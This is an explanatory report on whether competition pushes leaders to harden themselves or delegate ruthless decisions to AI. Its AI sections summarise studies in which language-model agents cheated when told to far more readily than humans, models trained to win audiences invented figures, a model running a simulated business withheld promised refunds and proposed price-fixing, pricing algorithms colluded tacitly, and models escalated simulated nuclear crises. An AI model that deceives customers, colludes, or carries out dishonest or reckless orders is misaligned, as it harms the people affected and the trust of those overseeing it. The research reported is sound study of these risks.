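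In the doping game, the best response to a doped rival is to dope, but the best response to a hawk is to play dove, because getting nothing is better than losing 15. A chief executive who learns that a competitor no longer fears a price war therefore has a reason to stay out of that competitor's markets rather than become fearless too.

She does have a reason to harden herself first. If she can convince her rival that she will never back down, he does best to yield, and she gets 10. For this to work, he has to know about the change and believe that she can't reverse it. An athlete's drug, by contrast, helps even if nobody knows about it. But both rivals may harden themselves at the same time, each hoping to be first. They would then fight at an expected loss of 15 each, and neither would be able to retreat.

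This depends on the prize being smaller than the harm from losing a fight. If the prize were 60 instead of 10, two hawks would get 10 each, a dove facing a hawk would still get nothing, and two doves would get 30 each. Being a hawk would be the better choice whatever the rival did, as in the doping game. So leaders are under pressure to match a reckless rival mainly when the prize is very large or losing a fight does little harm. Repeated contests can also make yielding less attractive, because a rival who wins once without a fight may challenge again.

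Johnson and Fowler show that the hawk-dove game is a special case of their model, in which hawks are infinitely overconfident and doves infinitely underconfident. A moderately overconfident player beats both. She claims more than a dove, but unlike a hawk she avoids rivals who are clearly stronger.

### Simulated wars

Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, tested overconfidence in a computer simulation of 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces. When deciding whether to attack, each state multiplied its own strength by a confidence factor, which was 1 for a state that judged its strength accurately and higher for an overconfident one. Its real strength determined whether it won, and the winner of a war took a province from the loser.

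Overconfident states came to dominate. In one typical run, the surviving states overestimated their strength about fourfold, though the average across many settings was nearer 1.6 times. States with extremely high confidence did badly. Johnson and colleagues attribute the result partly to a "lottery effect". Overconfident states fought more wars, so many perished, but a few won several in a row and grew too large for their neighbours to resist. They also tended to attack a weak state at the same time as others did, which forced it to divide its defences.

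The lottery effect is the same process that left six huge gamblers in the industry of 200 firms. A state deciding whether to become overconfident would care about its own chance of survival, which the final map doesn't show. The simulation also favoured attackers in some respects. Weak states could not form defensive alliances, and in the main runs the only loss from fighting was the lost province. When the researchers added a further loss from fighting for both sides, the advantage of overconfidence shrank. They do not claim that overconfidence still helps states today, and they cite research showing that countries that started wars have lost between a quarter and a half of them since 1500, and most of them since 1945.

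Experiments with people also link overconfidence to attacking. In wargames that Johnson and colleagues ran in 2006, players acted as political leaders in a dispute. Men, but not women, overestimated their chance of success, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Their overconfidence does not seem to have helped them, because those who expected to do best tended to do worst. The players may have treated the exercise as a game to win, so in *Dead Certain*, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) asked 130 men how they would respond as US president to a hijacking, a Taliban resurgence and a possible coup in Latin America. Men who were more confident that their policies would work chose more aggressive policies. But the policies were imaginary, so nobody could check whether they would have succeeded, and the experiment measured confidence rather than overconfidence. Choosing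 an attack may also have made the men more confident in it.

### Overconfident chief executives

Because researchers can't give chief executives a test of overconfidence, they infer it from what executives do with their own money. A chief executive's pay and reputation depend heavily on the company, so a cautious one reduces that risk by cashing in stock options once they are profitable. Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, classified executives who kept such options until they were about to expire as overconfident. These executives typically lost money by waiting, which counts against the idea that they had favorable inside information.

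Malmendier and Tate studied 394 large US firms between 1980 and 1994 and found that the odds of making an acquisition were 65 per cent higher under an overconfident chief executive. If 10 per cent of other chief executives bought a company in a given year, about 15.5 per cent of the overconfident ones would. The difference was greatest when the firm could pay without raising outside money. In the three days around the announcement, the buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.90 per cent if the chief executive was overconfident and 0.12 per cent if not. These falls reflect investors' initial expectations, not how the deals turned out. Malmendier and Tate obtained similar findings when they used press descriptions to measure overconfidence instead.

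Overconfidence may be more useful for innovation, where most projects fail and a cautious manager might try too few. In a presentation, Banerjee, Dai and colleagues cite two studies in which overconfident managers invested more in innovation. In one, David Hirshleifer and colleagues found that these managers' firms also obtained more patents for the same research spending, but only in innovative industries. A drug that made an executive overconfident might therefore help her at a software company but lead her to overpay for competitors at a cement company. Even in innovative industries, successful firms may attract confident chief executives rather than succeed because of them.

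### How promotion rewards lucky gamblers

Overconfident people can also reach the top without being good for the firm. The economists Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor modelled a contest in which several managers compete to succeed a retiring chief executive. In their model, overconfident managers underestimate risk and so take more of it, and one of them is therefore more likely to produce the best result.

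Suppose five cautious managers each earn a steady £10 million a year for the firm. Five bold managers each have an equal chance of earning £20 million or losing £4 million in any year, for an average of £8 million. Each year there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one bold manager beats all the cautious ones. If the board promotes whoever did best, it will almost always choose someone whose methods earn less on average. Even if the board averaged 20 years of results, a bold manager would still come first about 77 per cent of the time, because there are five of them and only one has to be lucky.

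*Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020) provides some evidence that overconfident executives can win out over rivals. They were more likely to become chief executive at firms with entrenched boards or busy directors, and the study suggests that such boards may mistake luck for skill. *Behavioral Corporate Finance*, a review of research on executives' biases, also concludes that selection does not stop biased managers from rising and that competition often helps them.

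Some boards may have good reason to want a bold leader. In Goel and Thakor's model, moderate overconfidence can benefit shareholders because it offsets a manager's reluctance to risk her job on a worthwhile project. But if the board rewards only the best result and treats a bad year no worse than a mediocre one, an ambitious manager improves her chance of promotion by gambling, even when the gamble is bad for the firm. Her cautious colleagues then have a reason to gamble too. A board could reduce this pressure by examining how much risk each candidate took, not just how much money they made.

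### Fearlessness and psychopathic traits

Psychopathic traits include fearlessness, charm, manipulativeness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt or empathy. Popular books often suggest that people with these traits make successful leaders. Paul Babiak and colleagues (2010) assessed 203 American managers and executives whom their companies had picked for development programmes. About 4 per cent scored high enough to count as psychopathic, a larger share than in the general population. Managers with higher scores were rated better at communication and strategic thinking but worse on management skill and overall accomplishments, so they seem to have impressed their companies despite performing worse.

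Karen Landay and colleagues (2019) found a similar but much weaker pattern when they pooled 92 samples. People with more psychopathic traits were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues found that hedge fund managers who showed more psychopathic tendencies in video interviews earned lower returns, which is evidence that ruthlessness doesn't help in one of the professions where people most expect it to.

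Fearlessness on its own may be more useful than the whole set of traits. Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues (2012) asked biographers and other experts to rate the personalities of US presidents. Presidents with more "fearless dominance", a mixture of boldness, charm and calm under pressure, also ranked higher in historians' surveys of presidential performance, including crisis management. Impulsive and antisocial traits were linked to misconduct. But the study included only people who became president, so it cannot show how many fearless politicians ruined their careers before reaching that office. The experts also knew how each presidency had turned out, and may have rated successful presidents as braver than they were.

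None of these studies followed people who became less fearful or less empathetic. A manager who was born calm has had decades to learn which dangers to take seriously without feeling afraid, but one who took a fear-reducing drug at 50 would not have had that practice.

### Understanding a rival without sharing his feelings

Psychologists distinguish affective empathy (sharing another person's feelings) from cognitive empathy (understanding what that person thinks and wants). A negotiator might do better with less affective empathy but would surely suffer from losing cognitive empathy. Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues compared the two in three studies of American business students (*Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, 2008).

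In the first two studies, pairs of students negotiated the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they could not agree on price alone. But the seller wanted money for a sailing trip and a job when he came back, and the buyer needed managers. Pairs who discovered this could agree on a lower price by including a job in the deal. In the first study, pairs who scored higher on a questionnaire about seeing things from other people's viewpoints were more likely to reach a deal, while scores for affective empathy made no significant difference.

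In the second study, the researchers told some buyers to imagine what the seller was thinking, some to imagine what he was feeling, and the rest to focus on their own role. In the third, they gave similar instructions to recruiters negotiating with a job candidate over eight issues, such as salary and holidays. Both sides could score more points if each gave way on the issues that mattered more to the other.

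| Instruction to the buyer or recruiter | Petrol station deals | Seller's satisfaction (1 to 7) | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on your own role | 39% | 5.0 | 5,515 | 5,446 |
| Imagine the other's feelings | 54% | 6.3 | 5,092 | 6,619 |
| Imagine the other's thoughts | 76% | 5.7 | 6,220 | 5,930 |

Negotiators who imagined the other side's thoughts did clearly better than those who focused on their own role, both at reaching a deal and at scoring points. The evidence that imagining the other side's feelings is a handicap is weaker. Recruiters who imagined the candidate's feelings scored 423 points fewer than those who focused on themselves, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The gap between 54 and 76 per cent in the petrol station deals could also be due to chance, though less easily. The empathetic recruiters did help the candidates,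 who gained about 1,170 points.

If an executive responded to this result by taking a drug that only suppressed her sympathy, it would not make her think harder about what her opponent wanted. She might end up like the buyers who focused on their own role and reached the fewest deals. The successful students had kept their feelings and followed a few lines of written advice, which costs nothing and has no side effects.

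Galinsky and colleagues open with the Cuban missile crisis, in which Tommy Thompson, an adviser who had lived with Khrushchev, suggested a way to let him claim a success. Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba, so Khrushchev could say he had saved it. Understanding his opponent did not spare Kennedy every concession, since he also privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. But if both leaders had refused to yield, they would have destroyed each other, so knowing what would allow Khrushchev to back down was more useful than fearlessness.

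Sharing feelings may help when people deal with each other repeatedly. Sellers were most satisfied with buyers who had imagined how the sellers felt, and a satisfied seller is more likely to come back. Scientific American's *Empathy in Negotiations Can Both Help and Hinder* describes later research, including a wargame in which players chose each round whether to disarm or attack, and reports that both kinds of empathy are useful in some situations. A negotiator who will never meet her opponent again may lose little by caring less about him, but most executives and diplomats have to deal with the same people again the next year.

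## Handing ruthless decisions to AI instead of changing oneself

An executive who thinks she is too soft for her job can delegate ruthless decisions instead of taking a drug to harden herself. She can hire a deputy who enjoys a fight to make or carry out those decisions, as leaders have long done, or she can have an AI system do it. If delegation gets her the results of a harder character, she has little reason to change her own.

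### Hiring a tougher agent

A tougher agent can be worth having even if he is no better at the job. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models owners who choose what to reward their managers for. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of $40 a unit, and the price is $100 minus $1 for every unit they produce in total. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 20 units, sells them at $60 each and earns $400.

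Now one owner adds a sales bonus large enough that her manager acts as if each unit cost only $25. He makes 30 units, and his rival's best response is to cut back to 15. The price falls to $55, so her firm earns $450 and the other $225. She has gained by appointing someone whose aims differ from her own. But the other owner can do the same. If each chooses her best bonus given the other's, each firm makes 24 units and earns $288. This is an enhancement race in which the owners change their managers' incentives instead of their own bodies.

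The bonus works only if the rival knows about it and believes it will stay, and the same is true when an executive hardens herself to make a competitor back down. Its value also depends on how the firms compete. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms set prices instead of quantities, owners do better with managers who compete less aggressively, because one firm's higher price encourages the other to raise its own. An owner may therefore want an agent who is gentler towards competitors than she is, which means customers pay more.

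People may also delegate to spare their consciences. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants could hire agents who gave little away, without having to order anyone to be mean.

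### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. In their first experiment, 597 Americans watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned a cent for every point reported, so reporting a one as a six earned an extra five cents. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple program do it.

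They instructed the program in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as reporting a six whenever the die showed a two. Others chose a set of example reports for it to learn from, which could be honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
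|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| Through explicit rules | about 75% |
| Through chosen examples | about 50% |
| Through a goal set on the dial | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 596 people chose whether to delegate or report the rolls themselves. About half delegated, and they were about as honest as participants in the first experiment. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a vague goal lets people profit from a lie without having to spell it out.

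That explanation fits the bottom half of the table better than the top. Someone who writes a rule turning twos into sixes states the lie explicitly, yet honesty still fell by 20 points, which the researchers had not expected. Delegating may make people slightly less restrained even when they have to give explicit instructions. The 15 per cent figure also rests on a strict measure, because a setting one notch away from full accuracy counted as cheating. Because the computer displayed the rolls, people who reported for themselves may have worried that the researchers could catch them.

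### Who obeys a dishonest request

Most people now instruct AI in ordinary language, as they would a colleague, so Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for both a human agent and an AI agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those written for humans and those written for AI. But when told to cheat as much as possible, AI agents fully complied about 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for human agents, even though the humans earned more by obeying.

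A tax experiment gave a similar result. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, knowing that 35 per cent of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted AI agents to declare 83 per cent of the income and human agents 85 per cent, so they asked for slightly more cheating from AI. When told to declare nothing, 61 per cent of AI agents and 26 per cent of human agents obeyed.

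But the human agents were no more likely than the AI agents to refuse outright, since 35 per cent of each group declared all the income. They were much more likely to compromise, with 39 per cent declaring part of the income, compared with 4 per cent of the AI agents. A principal who replaces her staff with AI may therefore lose the people who quietly soften an order, more than those who would defy it.

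The AI agents ran on GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all from 2024 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for current models. Köbis and colleagues also tested three warnings: a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat ban on misreporting. They tried each warning both in the model's standing instructions and at the end of the user's message. All six versions worked on GPT-4, the oldest model. The three newer models still mostly cheated at dice unless the ban came at the end of the user's message.

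A company could add such a ban automatically, but it would have to foresee every kind of cheating its customers might ask for. In the tax task, milder warnings at the end of the message also worked fairly well, except on Llama.

Principals can get a dishonest agent by selecting one, without asking for anything dishonest, as the debt-collection agency does when it promotes the man who brings in the most money. In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent by looking at its past die-roll reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

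### AI that competes for customers

An AI system may also become less honest because its owner trains it to win. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A larger model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou trained the models on the winning versions. The prompts told the models to be persuasive but stay faithful to the product description, the candidate's biography or the news article.

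After training, one version of Qwen won 57.5 per cent of social media contests against its untrained self. The share of its posts containing numbers that were not in the article rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Populist language in its campaign statements rose from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent.

Other results are weaker than they sound. El and Zou report a 14 per cent rise in misleading sales pitches from Llama after training, but the rate rose only from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. The results from the model that checked the pitches varied by more than that. In three passes over the untrained Llama's work, it flagged 1.8, 2.5 and 2.5 per cent. The share of Llama's posts with invented numbers fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent after training. When El and Zou described the audience by age, sex and income instead of by biography, invented numbers in campaign statements did not increase on average.

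Training to win made these models somewhat less honest in some tasks, much as competition had a small and uneven effect on people in the 45 experiments that Huber and colleagues ran. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them 56 per cent of the time. But real customers, unlike the simulated audience, can check claims and return disappointing products, which might discourage some of the lying.

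Stronger models have behaved worse in simulated businesses, at least when their instructions encouraged it. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs described how Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending-machine business. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance over a year. The model promised refunds it did not pay, and when it competed against other models it proposed that they all fix their prices. Because these instructions were close to a request for ruthlessness, the result is better evidence of obedience than of the effect of competition alone.

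Pricing software can keep prices high without being told to. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and his colleagues showed that simple learning algorithms in a simulated market could settle on prices above the competitive level, even though they could not communicate. Each learned to punish the other's price cuts. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, over an alleged price-fixing scheme. A landlord who would never call a competitor to agree on rents might feel comfortable buying a program that recommends them.

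### Simulated nuclear crises

War games are a harsher test of whether AI would be more ruthless than the people it replaces. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate simple simulated conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, against each other and against copies of themselves.

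Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one. The opponent was not told that this was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent escalated to threats of a full strategic strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused it twice after GPT-5.2 had chosen something slightly less extreme. The models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but none made a concession, even when losing badly.

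GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model, and it lost games because of it. In scenarios without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models. In those with a deadline, it won six out of eight, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. Payne notes that the deadline scenarios also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Without a deadline, Claude won all six of its games against other models, and it threatened a strategic strike in 64 per cent of its games overall. It usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but often went further once a conflict turned nuclear. A defence ministry choosing an AI adviser by win rate would have picked Claude over GPT-5.2, perhaps without noticing that it was also selecting for escalation.

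These games shouldn't be read as forecasts, for several reasons. The prompts gave the leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Every game had a winner, even after all-out nuclear war, so a model playing to win had less reason for caution than a real leader. Payne had no human players for comparison, though he cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

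Payne offers two explanations for the models' readiness to use nuclear weapons. They may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Or human restraint may be weaker than it looks, because no crisis has put it under enough pressure to break it. If the first explanation is right, following an AI's advice in a crisis would have some of the effect of a fear-reducing drug on a leader's decisions, even though the leader would be just as afraid.

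Handing over control might also make a leader's threats more convincing. Payne cites experiments suggesting that nuclear threats can be more credible when an automated system backs them, because a human is less able to call them off. If two leaders both did this, they would be like two hawks who cannot retreat. Payne says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but defence ministries are already exploring their use as advisers.

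### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can prohibit certain uses of its AI. The US military began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

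In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit any lawful use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that he gave Anthropic three days in February to accept this term, and that Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

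The government's case is mainly about who decides. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to radio station WFMD. But it did not want a contractor to be able to veto lawful operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that such a veto leaves commanders unsure whether a system they depend on will be available when they need it. Voters can also remove a president, but they have no say over a company's terms of service.

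Anthropic argues that the government punished it for refusing a demand. The government could have ended the contract and bought AI from someone else. It went further and barred defence contractors from any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court called the government's supporting record "slim". In August it set aside one of the two designations, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

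On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the second designation, which rests on a different law. It ruled by two to one that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that both judges who later formed the majority had stressed how unpredictable AI models are at a hearing in May.

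On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility. The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

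If Parnell described the department's intentions accurately, the Pentagon was not seeking a more ruthless AI. But it was unwilling to let the supplier set the AI's limits, and a government with worse intentions would be unwilling too.

### What delegation leaves to the principal

A leader who delegates decisions to an AI agent still has to choose the agent, set its goal and decide what needs her approval. Suppose an executive tells an AI system to cut costs by 10 per cent. If she has to approve each plant closure, she will face much of the hesitation she hoped to avoid. If she approves only the total, she may never find out that a town has lost its main employer. Not knowing spares her the distress, but it also means her sympathy for the town can't affect the decision.

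This distance might eventually change her as well. People who set a goal on a dial cheated far more than those who reported their own die rolls, and an official may find cheating even easier if he can also tell himself that a rival's AI would do the same. But these experiments measured what people did in a single session. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt and responsibility and found no clear pattern. Nobody knows whether a year of delegating harsh decisions makes people callous. To find out, a large company could randomly assign some managers to review individual dismissals and others to review only monthly totals, then compare how they treat staff in matters the AI does not handle.

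Delegating to AI can also leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A minister can hint at what he wants in conversation, but an AI system usually needs a written instruction, which a court or an inspector may later read. This should deter some explicit requests to cheat, but it also gives a cautious principal a reason to write a vague instruction, such as to maximise profit. Vague goals produced the most cheating in the die-roll experiment. An interface that required her to state which harms she would accept would remove the excuse of vagueness, though she might then prefer a supplier without that requirement.

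If a model refuses, the pressure moves to its designers. Suppose five companies sell equally good models and one of the models won't help with surveillance. The customer can easily switch to another, so the company whose model refuses loses the contract. If all five refused, the customer would have to accept the limit or build its own model. Each company therefore has a reason to loosen its rules even if all five would prefer to keep them. A law that binds them all would help by removing that reason, but not if the government that writes the law is also the customer.

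Customers can also change some models themselves. OpenAI's service refused to train GPT-4o-mini on El and Zou's election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks. Qwen and Llama are free to download, so no company could block their training. Each training run took an hour or two on a single processor.

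## Whether rivals' AI would press leaders to change themselves

Leaders who delegate work to AI usually keep the final approval for themselves. If a rival's AI acts in seconds, the time a leader takes to approve a decision may start to look like a weakness. She might then want to decide faster by changing her own character, so that she feels less doubt about risking the firm or less distress about casualties.

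There is no documented case of a leader doing this because of a rival's AI, so the argument that it will happen depends on whether the conditions for it exist. There are five:

1. The change gives her an advantage, or she believes it does.
2. She has a means of making it.
3. She can see that her rivals have changed, or she suspects it.
4. She could not do as well by appointing harder people or delegating to AI.
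5. No agreement can stop her and her rivals.

### Testing the conditions

The advantage is hard to demonstrate. Psychopathic traits, for example, seem to help people slightly in becoming leaders but not in leading well. But people can feel pressure to compete for an advantage that they only believe exists, as the runners who took a useless drug did. A leader whose AI produces a recommendation within seconds may blame her own caution whenever she loses, even if the recommendation was bad.

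The main obstacle today is that a leader has no quick, reliable way to make herself bolder or less sympathetic. The evidence on beta-blockers, testosterone and methylphenidate gives little reason to expect that any of them would reliably do either. Training and years in a harsh job may harden people more than these drugs do, but they take time. AI could conceivably provide a way. A leader could ask a system to argue against her misgivings whenever she had them, which would expose her to the persuasive but wrong arguments that worry Wei Dai. Nobody has tested whether months of this would change a person.

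Leaders would find it hard to tell whether their rivals had changed themselves. An executive may notice that a competitor now answers in one minute, but she wouldn't know whether he took a drug, hired a bolder deputy or let software decide. Software is the most likely explanation, so she would probably copy that. Suspicion alone could still persuade someone who hates the idea of changing her character but would do it if she thought others already had.

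An organisation can usually get what it wants by appointing a harder person or delegating to AI, without altering anybody, but this does not help the leader who loses her job. Suppose a chief executive has a 20 per cent chance of dismissal because the board finds her slow, and dismissal would cost her $10 million. A drug that halved the risk would be worth $1 million to her, even if the board could get the same result by hiring someone else.

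Agreements are feasible between firms in one country, where a legislature can bind them all, but much harder between hostile states. The argument therefore fails at present mainly because leaders have no reliable way to change themselves and can more easily delegate. A new drug would give them a way to change, and a law against delegation would remove the easier option.

### Ten minutes against one

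Suppose two freight companies compete for contracts that customers post online, and each contract goes to the first acceptable bid. One chief executive takes ten minutes to approve a bid and her rival takes one. When human analysts needed ten hours to work out the costs, her company took 610 minutes and his took 601, a difference of 1.5 per cent that slightly faster analysts could have made up.

Now both companies use AI that works out the costs in five seconds. She takes 605 seconds and he takes 65, so she loses every contract that both want. Her habits have not changed, but her approval now takes up 99 per cent of the total time, up from less than 2 per cent.

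The value of his speed depends on what he misses. Suppose that 90 of every 100 contracts earn £10,000 each, and the other ten have a hidden fault that her ten-minute review catches but his one-minute review misses. If each faulty contract loses £50,000, he wins all 100 and makes £400,000 while she makes nothing. If each loses £100,000, he loses £100,000 overall, and her slower review was the better choice.

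Even where speed matters, hardening herself may not help a leader. Suppose she takes ten minutes to approve a bid, seven reading and three wavering, while her rival takes one. A drug that stopped the wavering would still leave her six minutes behind, and she would lose every contract that goes to the faster bidder. The drug would change the result only where a deadline fell between seven and ten minutes. But if she let the AI approve small bids by itself, she would be faster than her rival on those. Competition on speed therefore pushes leaders to take themselves out of the decision more than to change themselves.

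AI also reduces the pressure on people to change themselves, because it does work that would otherwise require stamina and nerve. A junior banker has less reason to take a stimulant at three in the morning if software has finished the spreadsheet. War may also require less nerve. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) warns that autonomous weapons would let leaders attack without risking their own soldiers' lives, which removes one of the main deterrents to war. Presidents who could not bear to send troops might send drones without having to harden themselves.

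However, the decisions left to humans may be the most painful ones. Suppose a manager handles 100 staffing cases a month, of which five are distressing. If AI takes over the routine cases and her firm gives her 20 times as many staff to oversee, she will face 100 distressing cases a month. That would give her more reason to want a drug that stops her caring, even if she no longer needs one to stay awake.

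### What writers on AI and competition expect

Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to push people to hand decisions to machines. AI speeds up combat until people cannot assess the battlefield in time, so commanders give AI more control, which speeds up combat further. They suggest that leaders might accept a 10 per cent risk of human extinction if they thought that holding back meant a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. In a fictional scenario, they describe officers who would prefer every country to automate less but who reluctantly keep automating because they do not trust their adversaries to hold back. This resembles an enhancement race, but the officers change the chain of command instead of themselves.

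*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives selection a larger role. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that give it up, and decision-makers who resist this pressure to lose their positions to others who do not. States face a similar temptation, because AI systems under reliable control would not refuse orders out of personal conviction, as officials and soldiers sometimes do. They argue that these pressures could gradually leave humanity without influence over its own institutions.

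The closest they come to self-modification is a summary of Robin Hanson's 2016 book about uploads, which are computer copies of human minds. In Hanson's imagined economy, competition fills the world with short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. Even there, the workforce changes mostly through selection, since employers copy the workers they want instead of persuading the others to change.

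Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their influence shrinking may organise, strike or vote against the change, and the conflict could slow or reverse it. The criticism is fair, but it applies better to changes the public can see. Workers can protest against automated dismissals, but they are unlikely to learn if their chief executive has taken something to make dismissing them easier.

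In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks more generally whether people with good values have a built-in disadvantage. He separates two similar problems. One is an arms race, where everyone would be better off with fewer weapons and so has a reason to sign an agreement. The other is that some rivals may value power for its own sake, or be less cautious and reflective, and an agreement will not appeal to them.

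A leader who values her compassion would lose something important to her by hardening herself, so she would welcome a ban on doing so, as the runners in the doping game would welcome a ban on doping. A rival who considers his own compassion a nuisance would lose nothing by hardening himself, and might refuse to agree to the ban.

Carlsmith also separates the labour from the values that direct it. A parent who hires a guard to protect her children need not be strong herself, and a gentle leader could in principle have a powerful AI compete for her. On this view she keeps her character while using a ruthless rival's methods until the contest is over. But, as Carlsmith acknowledges, she may refuse to lie, steal or cause suffering, and so cannot copy everything her rival does. Her AI would have to observe the same limits or act against her values.

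The AI researcher Beren Millidge takes a more hopeful view in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), pointing out that human values evolved under severe competition. Compassion therefore cannot always be a handicap, although it evolved in small groups that were very different from a market full of AI systems.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026) expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI improves, which would limit how quickly AI affects society. They see institutions as a source of stability but also think they need serious reform. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), argues that fields where mistakes are dangerous adopt AI long after it is invented. If they are right, many leaders will have years before a rival who can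 approve a decision in one minute threatens them.

None of these writers focuses on leaders changing their own characters. Carlsmith comes closest, because he asks whether caution and reflection can survive competition, but he is concerned with which agents win in the long run. Hendrycks and Kulveit and their colleagues write about what leaders hand over to machines, and Kapoor and colleagues write about how institutions adapt. The prediction that rivals' AI would make leaders harden themselves extends these arguments, and most of the mechanisms they describe lead to delegation or replacement first.

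### Executives

A chief executive answers to a board, and through it to investors who can compare her results with competitors' every quarter. If they decide that her hesitation costs money, the obvious response is to replace her, because ordering her to take a drug would expose the company to lawsuits and might not work. The board is therefore most likely to get a harder leader by selecting one, and it may do so without noticing. If it promotes whoever closed the most deals in an AI-assisted division, it will tend to choose people who approved the AI's proposals quickly.

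An executive who sees this happening has a reason to change herself before the board acts, but she has easier options than taking a drug. She can let the AI approve larger deals alone, or hire a deputy who decides faster. If she does either, the board may start to wonder what it is paying her for.

### Officials

Voters choose leaders mainly on what they can see, so a candidate who wants to seem tough can talk tough without feeling that way in private. Once in office, a president or prime minister can surround himself with tough advisers, so his own softness need not limit his government's choices. Law also slows many decisions, and a government that needs a vote in parliament gains little from a leader who can decide in one minute instead of ten.

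A harder character is again most likely to spread through selection, in elections and the appointment of advisers. But deliberate self-change is more plausible for officials than for executives, because nobody can easily stop a head of government from taking a drug. Eden and Kennedy took stimulants to keep working, and AI that prepares briefings overnight might reduce that need. Leaders would probably be most tempted to suppress fear or sympathy in a military crisis, when they have minutes to decide and cannot consult parliament.

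### Commanders

Military officers face the most direct pressure, because superiors can tell them how fast to work. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) sent commanders a strategy for accelerating American "Military AI Dominance". Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Hegseth's instruction that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably pursue its users' aims. In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the Department of the Air Force expects every leader to champion the effort and calls carrying it out "not optional".

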